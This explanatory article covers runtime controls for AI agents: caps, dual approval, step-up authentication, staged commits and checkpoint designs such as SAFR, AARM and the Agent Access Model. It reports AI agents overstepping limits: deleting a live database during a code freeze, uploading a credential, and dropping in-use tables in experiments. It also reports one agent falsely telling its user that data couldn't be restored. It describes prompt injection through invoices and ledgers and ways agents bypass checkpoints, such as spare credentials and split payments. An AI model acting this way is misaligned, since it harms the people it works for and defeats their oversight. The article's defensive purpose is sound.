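# Limiting what an AI agent can do while it acts: exposure caps, dual control, step-up authentication and staged commits

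## The controls and the harms they are meant to limit

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, in several steps, on someone's behalf. It might pay invoices, change server settings or answer customers' messages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cyber-security agencies, says an agent typically combines an AI model that interprets a situation and decides what to do with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model alone only produces output. To affect anything outside, the agent has to make a tool call, which is a single request to run a command, send data or change something.

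An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Principals mostly give permission in advance and in general terms, such as permission to send email, write files in a particular folder or pay suppliers. An action is authorised if it is of a kind the agent has permission to take. But harm comes from particular actions, and permission to pay suppliers also covers a payment to the wrong supplier, for the wrong amount or at the wrong time.

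People who work with agents run into this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had opened a whole workspace to an agent and asked it to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects as well. It had stayed inside its permission the whole time. (These are people's recollections, and the researchers had no logs to check them against.)

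The same gap exists in business authority. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software access from the authority to make a business decision. In its constructed example, a junior underwriter has all the software access needed to approve a commercial-property policy, but the insurer's rules reserve the decision for a senior colleague because the property is worth $8.2 million. A system that checks only software access would allow the approval.

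### Four controls in the life of an action

A principal can limit an agent before it acts, by choosing what to permit, or afterwards, by auditing what it did. The principal can also intervene while the action is under way, when the agent has proposed a tool call or is halfway through a series of them and the full effect has not yet occurred. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% set constraints in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected the agent as it worked, and 52.3% checked the result at the end.

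Exposure caps, dual control, step-up authentication and staged commits apply while the agent is acting. They operate at a checkpoint, which is software outside the model that every consequential action must pass through before it takes effect.

An exposure cap is an enforced upper limit on the size, rate or running total of an agent's actions. If the cap on a single payment is $10,000, the checkpoint blocks a payment of $10,001, regardless of the agent's reasons.

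Under dual control, also called four-eyes review or maker-checker, one party proposes an action and a separate party must approve it. The US standards institute NIST defines *dual authorization* more narrowly. It requires at least two authorised people who can each detect a wrong procedure, whereas the party approving an agent's action might be another piece of software.

Step-up authentication means requiring fresh or stronger proof of identity during a session because an action is riskier. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), the internet standard for such requests, gives the example of a shop that requires stronger proof when a purchase passes a threshold. The shop's software estimates the threshold at the time of the purchase, and the login server could not have had this figure when the buyer logged in.

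A staged commit splits a change into plan, preview and apply stages. The agent first writes down what it will change, then a reviewer or a program looks at the expected effect, and the change is applied only after that.

### An accounts-payable agent and six kinds of harm

Suppose a mid-sized company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each to a purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. It handles about 200 invoices a day, most between $200 and $5,000, totaling around $300,000. A manager has to approve anything above $5,000 first. These figures and those in the mishaps below are invented.

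The simplest harm comes from a single oversized action. The agent misses a decimal point, reads $1,840.00 as $184,000, and makes one payment worth more than half of what the company normally spends in a day. The manager's approval should catch this if the rule applies to the amount the agent is about to pay, not the amount on the invoice. The AI company Anthropic reports a similar incident with its own computing jobs in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs in progress. An automated check stopped the commands.

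Many small acts can add up to the same loss without any of them looking odd. Suppose a supplier re-sends its invoices as reminders and the agent treats each reminder as a new bill. Twenty extra $900 payments a day total $18,000, or $396,000 over 22 working days. Each payment is well below the manager's threshold, and a reviewer who opened one would find a real supplier and a plausible sum.

Some acts do harm mainly because nobody can take them back. The payables agent writes to a supplier to confirm a payment and attaches the full ledger, which includes every competitor's prices. The company can apologise and ask the supplier to delete the file, but the supplier has already seen the prices. Anthropic also reports a near miss of this kind, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and its fallback was to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

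An agent can act on the wrong target while getting everything else right. For example, if two suppliers have nearly the same name, it might pay the right amount on the right day to the wrong one. A limit on payment size would not catch this mistake, because the amount is correct.

An attacker can also hijack the agent or a user's session. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a line of white text in a PDF invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks. An attacker can hijack a session without tricking the model, by taking over a browser in which a finance clerk is already logged in and giving the agent orders that look exactly like the clerk's.

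An action based on an outdated approval is easy to overlook because everyone involved may have behaved well. Suppose a manager approves a $12,000 invoice on Monday, the warehouse sends back a third of the goods on Tuesday, and the agent pays the full $12,000 on Wednesday based on Monday's approval. In an insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 approves one for $4,800. Before the money is sent, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the estimated loss is now above the agent's limit.

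These six kinds overlap. A hijacked agent will probably attempt one large payment or many small ones, and the money will go to the wrong account. They are still worth separating because a rule that catches one kind can miss another. The reminder invoices pass any per-payment limit, and the stale $12,000 passes a check that covers only manager approval.

### What can be undone

How much any of this matters depends largely on whether the company can get back to where it was. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines three grades of reversibility. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. In symbols, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where exec means carrying out the action and id is the operation that changes nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring the world into an acceptable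 state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if its cost is prohibitive.

The scheme is older than AI agents. Garcia-Molina and Salem described it for databases in 1987 and called it a saga, which is a long transaction split into shorter ones, with compensating actions to run if a later step fails.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives clearing a draft text field as an example of a reversible action. Compensation is a second action, such as a refund, that offsets the effect of one that cannot be undone. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing, and that it may not reverse every outside consequence. A refund can fail, for example, if the supplier has gone bankrupt.

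Real reversibility is also rarer than undo buttons suggest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even with all that in place, restoring an earlier state can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved copy of a whole file after an agent had edited one paragraph and a later, legitimate edit had changed another. In all four of their test files, this returned the file exactly to its starting state and so erased the legitimate edit too.

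Papers differ on how to classify payments. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements among the irreversible actions. *CoAgent* (2026), which covers several agents working on the same systems at once, names payments and external email as operations with no reverse "at any cost". Yet a refund is one of the most familiar forms of compensation. Much of the disagreement seems to be over who has to act. In *CoAgent*, a reverse step must be one that the software can run by itself at any time, whereas a refund depends on the supplier deciding to send the money back. Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensation, but only where a known further action leads to an accepted state at a bounded cost, and they warn that a nominal refund does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

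For the payables agent, the grade depends on who receives the payment and how much time has passed. A payment still waiting in the company's own queue is reversible. Once it reaches a supplier the company has used for ten years, it is compensable, since the supplier can deduct the excess from the next bill. If the same sum goes to a fraudster who empties the account within the hour, the money is lost. The tool call looks much the same in all three cases, so a grade fixed to the tool would be wrong in at least two.

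Grading is a matter of judgement even for specialists. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-step scale, which adds "no effect" and "hard to recover" to the three grades. Of the 203 tools with some effect, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 18 compensable. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance. His ratings matched the draft on 75 of them and were more severe on nearly all the others. A review by one person, who is also an author, cannot settle which set is right, but the mismatch suggests that an organisation should write down its reasons for considering an action recoverable.

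Reversible harm can still be severe. A compensable payment, for example, can leave a company unable to make its next payroll. Anthropic combines reversibility and severity in a ten-point scale for grading harm, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database that customers depend on scores 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scores 10.

### Why an agent takes a harmful action

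The six kinds of harm describe what goes wrong but not why. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the classifier that vets its coding agent's actions, lists four causes.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works like a password to a code repository, to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic notes that this behavior is hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far.

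An honest mistake is a misjudgement of how far an action reaches, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a private test copy. Anthropic gives an example that fits, though it classes the case under parameters the agent inferred. A user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. The payables agent would be making the same error if it confused its two similarly named suppliers.

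The third cause on Anthropic's list is prompt injection, and the last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the list, it reported that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

The same harm can have different causes. A payment to a stranger's account might come from a mistake, an injected instruction or a misaligned model, and the checkpoint receives the same tool call each time. Anthropic concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, so designers can build controls around the action without first diagnosing the agent. However, the list covers only the agent's own conduct, and two of the harms to the payables company can occur even when the agent behaves normally. An intruder in the clerk's session can give orders that the agent faithfully carries out, and Monday's approval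 can become outdated while the agent is waiting to use it.

### Which control is for which harm

Exposure caps limit the harm from a single oversized act and from small acts that add up. Dual control guards against wrong targets, irreversible acts and agents redirected by prompt injection, because a party that did not propose the action reviews it. Step-up authentication guards against hijacked sessions, since an intruder who controls a user's browser may not have the user's phone or fingerprint. Staged commits also guard against irreversible acts and wrong targets, because a preview shows what will change, and for whom, before the change takes effect. To guard against out-of-date approvals, dual control and staged commits also need an execution grant, which is a short-lived permission for one exactly described action. With such a grant, approval of an invoice on Monday does not carry over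 if the invoice has changed by Wednesday.

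## The checkpoint that holds an action before it takes effect

All four controls need a checkpoint that can stop a tool call after the agent makes it but before it takes effect. An exposure cap doesn't limit the agent unless software enforces it, and a manager's approval is no use once the bank has sent the payment. The controls' effectiveness therefore depends on how well the checkpoint works.

### One payment, step by step

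Suppose the payables agent has matched an invoice from a packaging supplier and is about to pay the $4,120 due. It makes a tool call that gives the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the invoice number. The checkpoint holds this call as a proposal instead of letting it go straight to the bank.

The checkpoint first puts the request into a standard form. The same payment could arrive as a request to the bank's payment software or as a row in a batch file, or with its amount written as 412,000 cents, and a rule written for one of these might miss the others. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also requires the software to freeze the request at this stage. The frozen record includes the operation, the recipient and every detail that affects the action's scope, and the software must later execute that same record. Otherwise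 the amount could change between the check and the payment. Existing proofs of identity don't prevent this. Silverlock points out that one current standard proves which program sent a web request and to what address, but doesn't cover the body of the request, where the amount would normally be.

The checkpoint then looks up which agent made the request and on whose behalf, which rules apply to supplier payments, and how much the agent has already paid that day. It should also take the supplier's bank account number from the company's own records. If it relied on the number in the agent's message, an attacker could put a new number in the invoice, and the checkpoint would have nothing to compare it with.

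The checkpoint then applies the rules and returns a decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using fixed rules to judge how risky a request is. If a language model judged the risk instead, untrusted content that came with the request could mislead it into rating the request as harmless. AWS allows a model's rating as an extra input, as long as fixed rules then check it.

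If the decision is yes, a separate program called a connector sends the payment. The connector holds the bank credentials and the agent never sees them, so the agent can request a payment but can't make one. AWS describes a similar arrangement for human approvers, in which the approval application holds the credentials that restart a paused workflow and the reviewer only answers yes or no.

### Why the rule has to sit outside the model

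Nothing forces an agent's actions to agree with an instruction in its prompt, such as "never pay more than $5,000 without approval". Writing that instruction would be much easier than building a checkpoint, and it would probably work most of the time. But the model only takes the instruction into account, along with the rest of its text, when it produces its next action. It can repeat the rule correctly and then make a tool call that breaks it.

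The best-known example is from July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, records that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It ran destructive commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent acknowledged that there was a freeze and that it had violated it. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

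Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive publicly accepted that the deletion happened. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible confession without any access to why it acted. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had working access to the live database. Replit's announced fixes included automatically separating development databases from live ones, which takes the decision away from the model. A checkpoint could have enforced the freeze with a single rule that blocked every change to the live database until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

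Silverlock argues that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Text that an attacker hides in an invoice reaches the model through the same input as the company's instructions, and the model may follow either. Instructions are still useful because they lead the model to propose fewer bad actions. Silverlock argues that a prompt should express what the principal wants, and that enforcement should happen where the tool call or network connection takes place.

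### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such a checkpoint, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. In its announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS describes SAFR as an "industry-developed framework" with checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries out its tasks.

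SAFR is an industry paper, not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR also sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't claim to predict future guidance. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS, when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, made no commitment and gave no timeline. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026), also from a law firm, points to earlier MAS frameworks that began as voluntary industry work and later shaped supervision, and advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. That advice is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast.

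MAS's supervisory guidelines on AI risk are a separate document. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, that they start to apply a year later, and that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

SAFR's four components work on a shared record called the governance envelope. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), by the law-firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, describes the envelope as setting out what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For the packaging supplier, it would contain the $4,120 payment, the reason (an invoice is due) and the matching purchase order.

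The agent identity component checks the envelope first. It must match the proposed action to an agent in the institution's register before any other evaluation begins, so it stops a payment request from an unregistered program even if the request is otherwise ordinary.

The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which can come from company policy, regulation, the terms of a product or a customer's mandate. Because the rules are in one place, a finance director can lower the approval threshold from $5,000 to $3,000 by changing one entry, and no engineer has to rewrite the agent's prompt.

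The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and returns one of four outcomes listed by Rajah & Tann Asia. "Deny" blocks the action, "escalate" holds it until a person has reviewed it, and "auto-execute" lets it through. "Observe" also lets it through but marks it for closer monitoring, according to Majewski (2026), who calls this outcome "flag" in *Taming the Agent*.

At the payables company, the engine might auto-execute the $4,120 payment, escalate a $12,000 one, and deny a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. It might let the first small payment to a new supplier go through and observe it. If the supplier is fraudulent, observing helps the company find out sooner, but the money will already have left. Observing therefore suits actions that the company can reverse or compensate for, and is a poor choice for an email with the full ledger attached.

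The audit log is an append-only record of every decision, built to reveal tampering. Each entry holds the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Institutions can connect an agent to SAFR through native integration, where the agent produces a governance record before each action, or through a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's outgoing requests. Native integration should give a fuller record, since the agent can attach its reasons and evidence, but it relies on the agent to declare what it is about to do. A gateway doesn't need the agent's cooperation, though it may capture little beyond the request itself. The gateway looks safer for an agent that might be under an attacker's influence, and it seems an institution could use both, with the gateway catching whatever the agent fails to declare.

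The industry members have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement, which shows that firms can fit it to real tasks. MAS's announcement does not include counts of the bad actions that the checkpoints caught or the good ones that they delayed, so it is unclear how much harm SAFR prevents.

### How AARM and the Agent Access Model differ from it

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification by an independent researcher, also intercepts an agent's actions before they run. Its main addition is a record of what the user asked for, what the agent has done since, and what data it has read. The checkpoint judges each new action against that record. Errico's example is an agent with permission to query a customer database and send email. Either action is fine alone, so a checkpoint that judged them separately would allow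 both, even though reading customers' personal details and then emailing someone outside the company may be a data breach.

Context can also make a dangerous-looking action acceptable. For example, an agent may be right to delete database records if the user has just asked it to clean up test data. Errico keeps a separate class of actions, such as dropping a production database, that are forbidden in any context.

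The Agent Access Model intercepts an agent's actions in the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, and at the network connection through which the agent's traffic leaves. Before a task starts, the principal's approved template sets a limit on what the agent may do, and the harness denies everything else. During the task, this limit can only be tightened. When the agent is about to receive sensitive data, a mechanism that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet holds the data back, removes the abilities the policy specifies, and only then releases the data.

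Silverlock gives a finance example, which is constructed and not a test result. A nightly agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary for the finance team. The report is sensitive, so before the agent sees it, the ratchet cuts off the routes back to the processor and its support desk. One of the ledgers contains planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do this, the harness blocks it. The network separately blocks any direct connection to the same destination. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker had taken over.

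The three designs also differ in the decisions they can return. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, most agent-governance systems return a yes-or-no decision. All three designs have at least one option in between.

| What happens to the action | SAFR | AARM | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs as proposed | Auto-execute | Allow | Allow, if the task's policy names it |
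| It runs with extra monitoring | Observe | No separate decision | No separate decision |
| It runs in a changed form | No separate decision | Modify | No separate decision |
| It waits for further approval | Escalate | Step-up authorisation | A person may release a high-risk action that is already under the ceiling |
| It waits because the facts are unclear | No separate decision | Defer | No separate decision |
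| It doesn't run | Deny | Deny | Deny, which is the default |

Modify would let the checkpoint send the payables agent's email to a supplier without the attached ledger. Defer is for cases where the checkpoint has too little information to decide confidently. Errico gives the example of an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance window, which could be legitimate or an attack. SAFR would presumably send such a case to a person under escalate, while AARM can also wait for more information.

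Errico and Silverlock disagree about where to put the effort. Errico wants better-informed decisions, with a checkpoint that assesses whether an action makes sense given the user's request. Silverlock wants the agent to have fewer abilities, so that there is less to decide. He doesn't reject judgements about intent altogether, but he warns that an attacker can shape the apparent intent through the same text that misleads the agent. AWS has a similar worry about models that rate risk. But to set a low ceiling on the agent's abilities, someone must know in advance what the task requires. That's easy for an agent that only pays invoices and much harder for a general assistant, whose ceiling would have to be so high that session context might be the only way to tell a good email from a bad one. The payables company could reasonably start with a low ceiling and add context checks for the few actions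 that remain dangerous under it.

### What the guarantee depends on

A checkpoint can guarantee that no payment breaks a rule only if every payment goes through it. Silverlock says his own design's guarantee holds only if nothing can bypass the enforcement points and the system behind them blocks when it fails.

Covering every route is hard because an agent that can run code can often reach the outside world without using its official tools, for example by starting another program that opens its own internet connection. A tool on someone else's server may also have connections that don't pass through the company's harness. Silverlock therefore wants network controls as well as a harness. Network controls cover connections that the harness missed, but they can usually identify only where traffic is going. The harness is needed to tell a payment from a balance enquiry. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic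 each disclosed incidents in which their agents had reached other organisations' systems during testing or training.

Errico lists four places to intercept an agent's actions: a gateway on the protocol that connects agents to tools, code inside the agent's software, monitoring in the operating system's kernel, and hooks supplied by the software vendor. They differ in how easily an agent can get around them. A gateway misses anything that doesn't use its protocol. Kernel monitoring is much harder to avoid, but at that level a supplier payment looks like a program sending encrypted data, so a rule about dollar amounts is difficult to apply.

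The agent must also have no second credential. If it knows a working password for the bank, it can pay without going through the connector. Extra credentials tend to accumulate when, for example, an engineer leaves a key in a configuration file or a clerk saves a login in the browser that the agent uses. An agent can also inherit the permissions of the person who starts it, as one did at Amazon. Silverlock's remedy is a credential that expires when the task ends and works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives.

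In November 2026, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun said some users were giving agents the logins to their financial accounts, and he advised against it (The Business Times, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). An agent with its owner's full login can do whatever the owner can, and the bank may be unable to tell the two apart.

Finally, a checkpoint that fails has to block the action, which engineers call failing closed. Quieter failures are easier to mishandle than an obvious crash. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, warns against treating a failed lookup as if it had returned "no" or zero. Suppose the service that adds up the day's payments times out and the checkpoint fills in $0. Every payment then looks like the first of the day, and a daily cap stops working without any error message. The paper says that when a required fact is missing,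 the system should hold off or pass the case to a person, and name the missing fact. In its example of a system that approves product reviews, an unavailable policy service sends every case to "pending review". The checkpoint also needs a safe default for when an approver doesn't respond. AWS advises setting a time limit on approvals, with a fallback that typically blocks the operation.

Because the checkpoint fails closed, a day-long outage leaves about 200 suppliers unpaid, and somebody in the finance department will want a way around the checkpoint. An emergency route is reasonable if it goes to a person who uses their own login. Giving the agent direct access to the bank, even for an afternoon, would create the second credential that the company was trying to avoid.

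### When a route is missed

Suppose the connector breaks, a clerk lets the agent use the bank's website, and the login stays saved in the browser. A payment through the website now avoids all four controls. No cap applies, nobody approves the payment, the bank asks for no new proof of identity, and there is no preview. All four controls depend on payments going through the checkpoint, so they aren't separate layers of protection. The company can then lose as much as the bank's own limits and the account balance allow.

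The missed route also weakens the checks on payments that do go through the checkpoint. Say the company has a daily cap of $320,000, and the agent has paid $290,000 through the checkpoint and $60,000 through the website (again, invented figures). The company has spent $350,000 and is over its cap, but the checkpoint has counted only $290,000 and will allow another $30,000.

An auditor who reads only the audit log won't notice any of this, because every entry in it is true. To find the missing route, the company has to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor the checkpoint controls, such as the bank statement. Any payment on the statement without a matching log entry must have bypassed the checkpoint. A daily comparison would find the website payments by the next morning. That is soon enough to recover an overpayment from a long-standing supplier, but probably too late if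 the money went to a fraudster.

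## Exposure caps on amount, rate and total

An exposure cap is the easiest of the four controls to automate, since the checkpoint only has to compare a number with a limit. Choosing that number is harder, because the designer has to decide what to count, whose actions to add together and over what period. A careless choice on any of these can allow a loss much bigger than the cap.

### Types of cap

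The payables agent already has a cap on single actions, because it can't pay more than $5,000 unless a manager approves. The company could add other caps. The limits in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Type of cap | Example | A loss that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | $5,000 for one payment | Hundreds of payments just under $5,000 |
| Total per time window | $320,000 a day | One payment of $184,000 early in the day |
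| Number per time window | 60 payments an hour | A few very large payments |
| Per counterparty | $5,000 a day to one supplier | Small payments to many fake suppliers |
| Per agent | $320,000 a day for the payables agent | The same amount again through a second agent |
| Across all agents | $400,000 a day for the whole company | One agent using up the whole allowance |

Which cap catches a problem depends on how the harm is spread out. For example, the agent makes twenty extra $900 payments a day in response to one supplier's reminders. These raise the daily total from about $300,000 to about $318,000, which is still under the daily cap of $320,000. The cap per supplier would block the sixth reminder payment, after $4,500 had been paid. To apply that cap, the checkpoint has to identify which payments go to the same supplier. It should group them by bank account as well as by name, because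 otherwise a fraudster with ten supplier records would get a separate allowance for each.

Caps can also limit quantities other than money. An agent that manages servers could be limited to stopping ten machines per hour, and one that writes to customers could be limited to 50 messages a day. When Anthropic's coding agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, a limit of this kind would have blocked the commands even if Anthropic's automated check had missed them. For these caps, the checkpoint has to count effects rather than tool calls, because a single database command can delete a million rows and a single email can go to a list with 5,000 members. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), which applies ideas from insurance to AI agents, lists rows touched and recipient-list length among the quantities that a fixed cap can limit.

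### Many payments just under the limit

If the company had only the $5,000 cap on single payments, a faulty or hijacked agent could make 200 payments of $4,900, no more payments than it makes on a normal day. Each would pass the check, and together they would move $980,000, more than three times the company's usual daily spending.

With a daily cap of $320,000 as well, the checkpoint would let through only 65 of these payments, worth $318,500. That's still a serious loss, but a cap much below $300,000 would block ordinary business. An attacker who starts early enough can use the whole cap before the real invoices arrive, though the company would notice when its ordinary payments started to fail. An attacker who took only $15,000 a day would leave enough room under the cap for normal spending, and could go unnoticed for weeks. A much lower cap for suppliers added in the past month would reduce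 both losses, since a fraudster's account is probably new to the company.

### Three agents and one balance

Now suppose the company runs three copies of the agent under one shared daily cap, and $10,000 of the cap is left. Each agent asks to pay $8,000 at about the same moment. If the checkpoint handles the requests in parallel, it may read the balance for all three before recording any payment. It finds $10,000 each time and approves each payment, so the company spends $24,000, which is $14,000 more than the cap allowed. Programmers call this a race condition. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because it only happens when requests arrive almost together.

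To prevent it, the checkpoint has to check the balance and subtract the payment in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation, so that no other request can read the balance in between. The first request reserves $8,000 and leaves $2,000, and the other two fail.

The reservation has to come before the payment. If the bank rejects the payment, the checkpoint can release the $8,000. If the bank never replies, the checkpoint should keep the reservation until somebody has found out whether the money left, because releasing it too early would let the agents spend the same allowance twice.

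### A cap that resets at midnight

A daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent pay out $320,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $320,000 at 12:02 a.m. The company loses $640,000 in four minutes without any breach of the cap. A rolling window counts everything the agent has paid in the previous 24 hours, including the first $320,000, so the checkpoint blocks the second batch.

More generally, let *C* be the cap, *w* the length of the window and *T* the time that passes before someone stops the agent. With a rolling window, the agent can spend at most *C* × ⌈*T*/*w*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With fixed resets, it can spend up to *C* × (⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1), because the same stretch of time can overlap one more window. For a daily cap of $320,000, the rolling and fixed limits are $320,000 and $640,000 over four minutes, and $960,000 and $1.28 million over a 72-hour weekend. Under either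 method, the possible loss keeps growing until someone stops the agent, so a daily cap works well only if the company can react within a day or so.

With a rolling window, the checkpoint must store the time and amount of every recent payment, and a big batch on Monday afternoon can hold up payments on Tuesday morning. A rolling daily window still lets the agent spend the whole $320,000 in one minute. A second cap of, say, $60,000 in any hour would give people time to step in.

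### Quote, bind, commit

Payments are easy to cap because each has a known amount. It's less obvious how much of a budget deleting a database table should use. Chen's design, the Actuarial Action Interface, puts deletions and payments on one scale. Before an action runs, the software estimates how much more loss the action could cause than a safe alternative would, and subtracts that estimate from a budget, much as an insurer sets aside a reserve against a policy.

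The safe alternative, or safe default, depends on which of Chen's seven classes an action belongs to. Reading data, adding data and small monetary actions such as coupons go ahead unchanged, at no charge. An edit becomes a preview of the change, a destructive action becomes a log entry of what the agent proposed, and a large payment becomes a draft that a person has to approve. An action that binds an outside party, such as filing a legal document, is referred to a person.

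An action that might need part of the budget then goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The software puts the proposal into a standard form, checks that it makes sense in the current state of the system, looks up the safe default and calculates the reserve *c̄* = *c̃* + *q*. Here *c̃* is the best estimate of the extra loss and *q* is a safety margin. Nothing outside changes, and neither does the budget. If the proposal is ambiguous, the software lists up to five plausible readings and takes the highest reserve among them, so an agent can't get a lower charge by being vague.
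2. **Bind.** The software compares the reserve with what remains in a shared ledger. If the reserve fits, the software subtracts it atomically, which rules out the problem with the three agents, and issues a token that permits this one action. If it doesn't fit, the safe default runs or a person decides.
3. **Commit.** A separate program redeems the token and carries out the action, provided that the action, the rules and the relevant data still match the quote. If they don't, the software has to make a new quote or use the safe default.

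The ledger keeps the whole reserve even when the action turns out to do no harm, so an agent can use up its budget on a long series of harmless actions. Chen accepts this in return for a guarantee about losses.

The guarantee has two conditions. For each action *s* that the software allows, the extra loss *L*ₛ must stay within the reserve *c̄*ₛ with probability at least 1 − *α*ₛ, given everything that has happened so far. The permitted failure probabilities *α*ₛ must also add up to no more than a chosen *α*. It then follows that

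P(total loss ≤ total reserve at every point) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The ledger never reserves more than the budget, so the total loss can exceed the budget only if at least one reserve is too small. The chance of that is at most the sum of the individual reserves' chances of being too small.

The condition on single reserves would be hard to verify. If the payables company chose *α* = 5% and divided it evenly over 200 payments, each reserve would have to be large enough in 99.975% of cases. Checking that would take many thousands of past payments, and a hijacked agent's payments might look nothing like them. Chen leaves a direct test of this condition to a later version of the software.

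For plain payments, the company can avoid the problem by reserving the full amount. The money that leaves can't exceed the reserved amount, so the condition always holds for that kind of loss, and the design becomes an ordinary cap on the running total. The company would need the statistics only for actions such as deletions, where the loss isn't known in advance.

### What Chen's experiments found

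In Chen's largest experiment, three language models each worked through four database maintenance scenarios 30 times, and Chen replayed the resulting 360 sequences of proposals under budgets of different sizes. The losses are in dollars but come from a scoring model. There was no loss with a budget of 5,250 units, and the average loss was $227 at 6,250. At 6,500, the budget covered dropping a table. The agent then carried out a destructive action in 53.3% of the sequences, and the average loss jumped to $947, compared with about $1,075 with no limit. The limit therefore worked well until the budget covered the worst action, and after that it reduced losses only slightly.

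A simulation of five customer-service cases is more useful for comparing a running budget with a per-action cap. The per-action cap released about 75% of the agent's authority (a weighted share of the actions it proposed), with an average loss of $287, barely better than the $302 with no cap. A running budget of 700 units released 77%, with an average loss of $147. These losses include a charge for wrongly refusing a customer, so a system couldn't get a perfect score by blocking everything. This is decent evidence that running totals add protection beyond per-action caps, though Chen designed both the cases and the loss model.

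A budget that suits one job may be useless in another. Chen reports that releasing half of the agent's authority took 289 units in the refund simulation and 6,457 in the database experiment, 22 times as much. (Another passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000.)

Chen also ran three models live on a real database, with two tasks and five runs of each. With a budget of 500 units, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was nearly guaranteed because 500 units couldn't cover any of the harmful actions. With 6,500 units, two OpenAI models each dropped an in-use table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. After a refusal under the 500-unit budget, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more actions that would count against the budget, depending on the model and the task.

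### Splitting an action to avoid the charge

Chen's first version could still be bypassed with many small payments. In a test with a budget of 500 units, the software blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675. Ten $50 coupons are worth the same in total, but each was small enough to need no reserve, so the software allowed all ten without using any of the budget.

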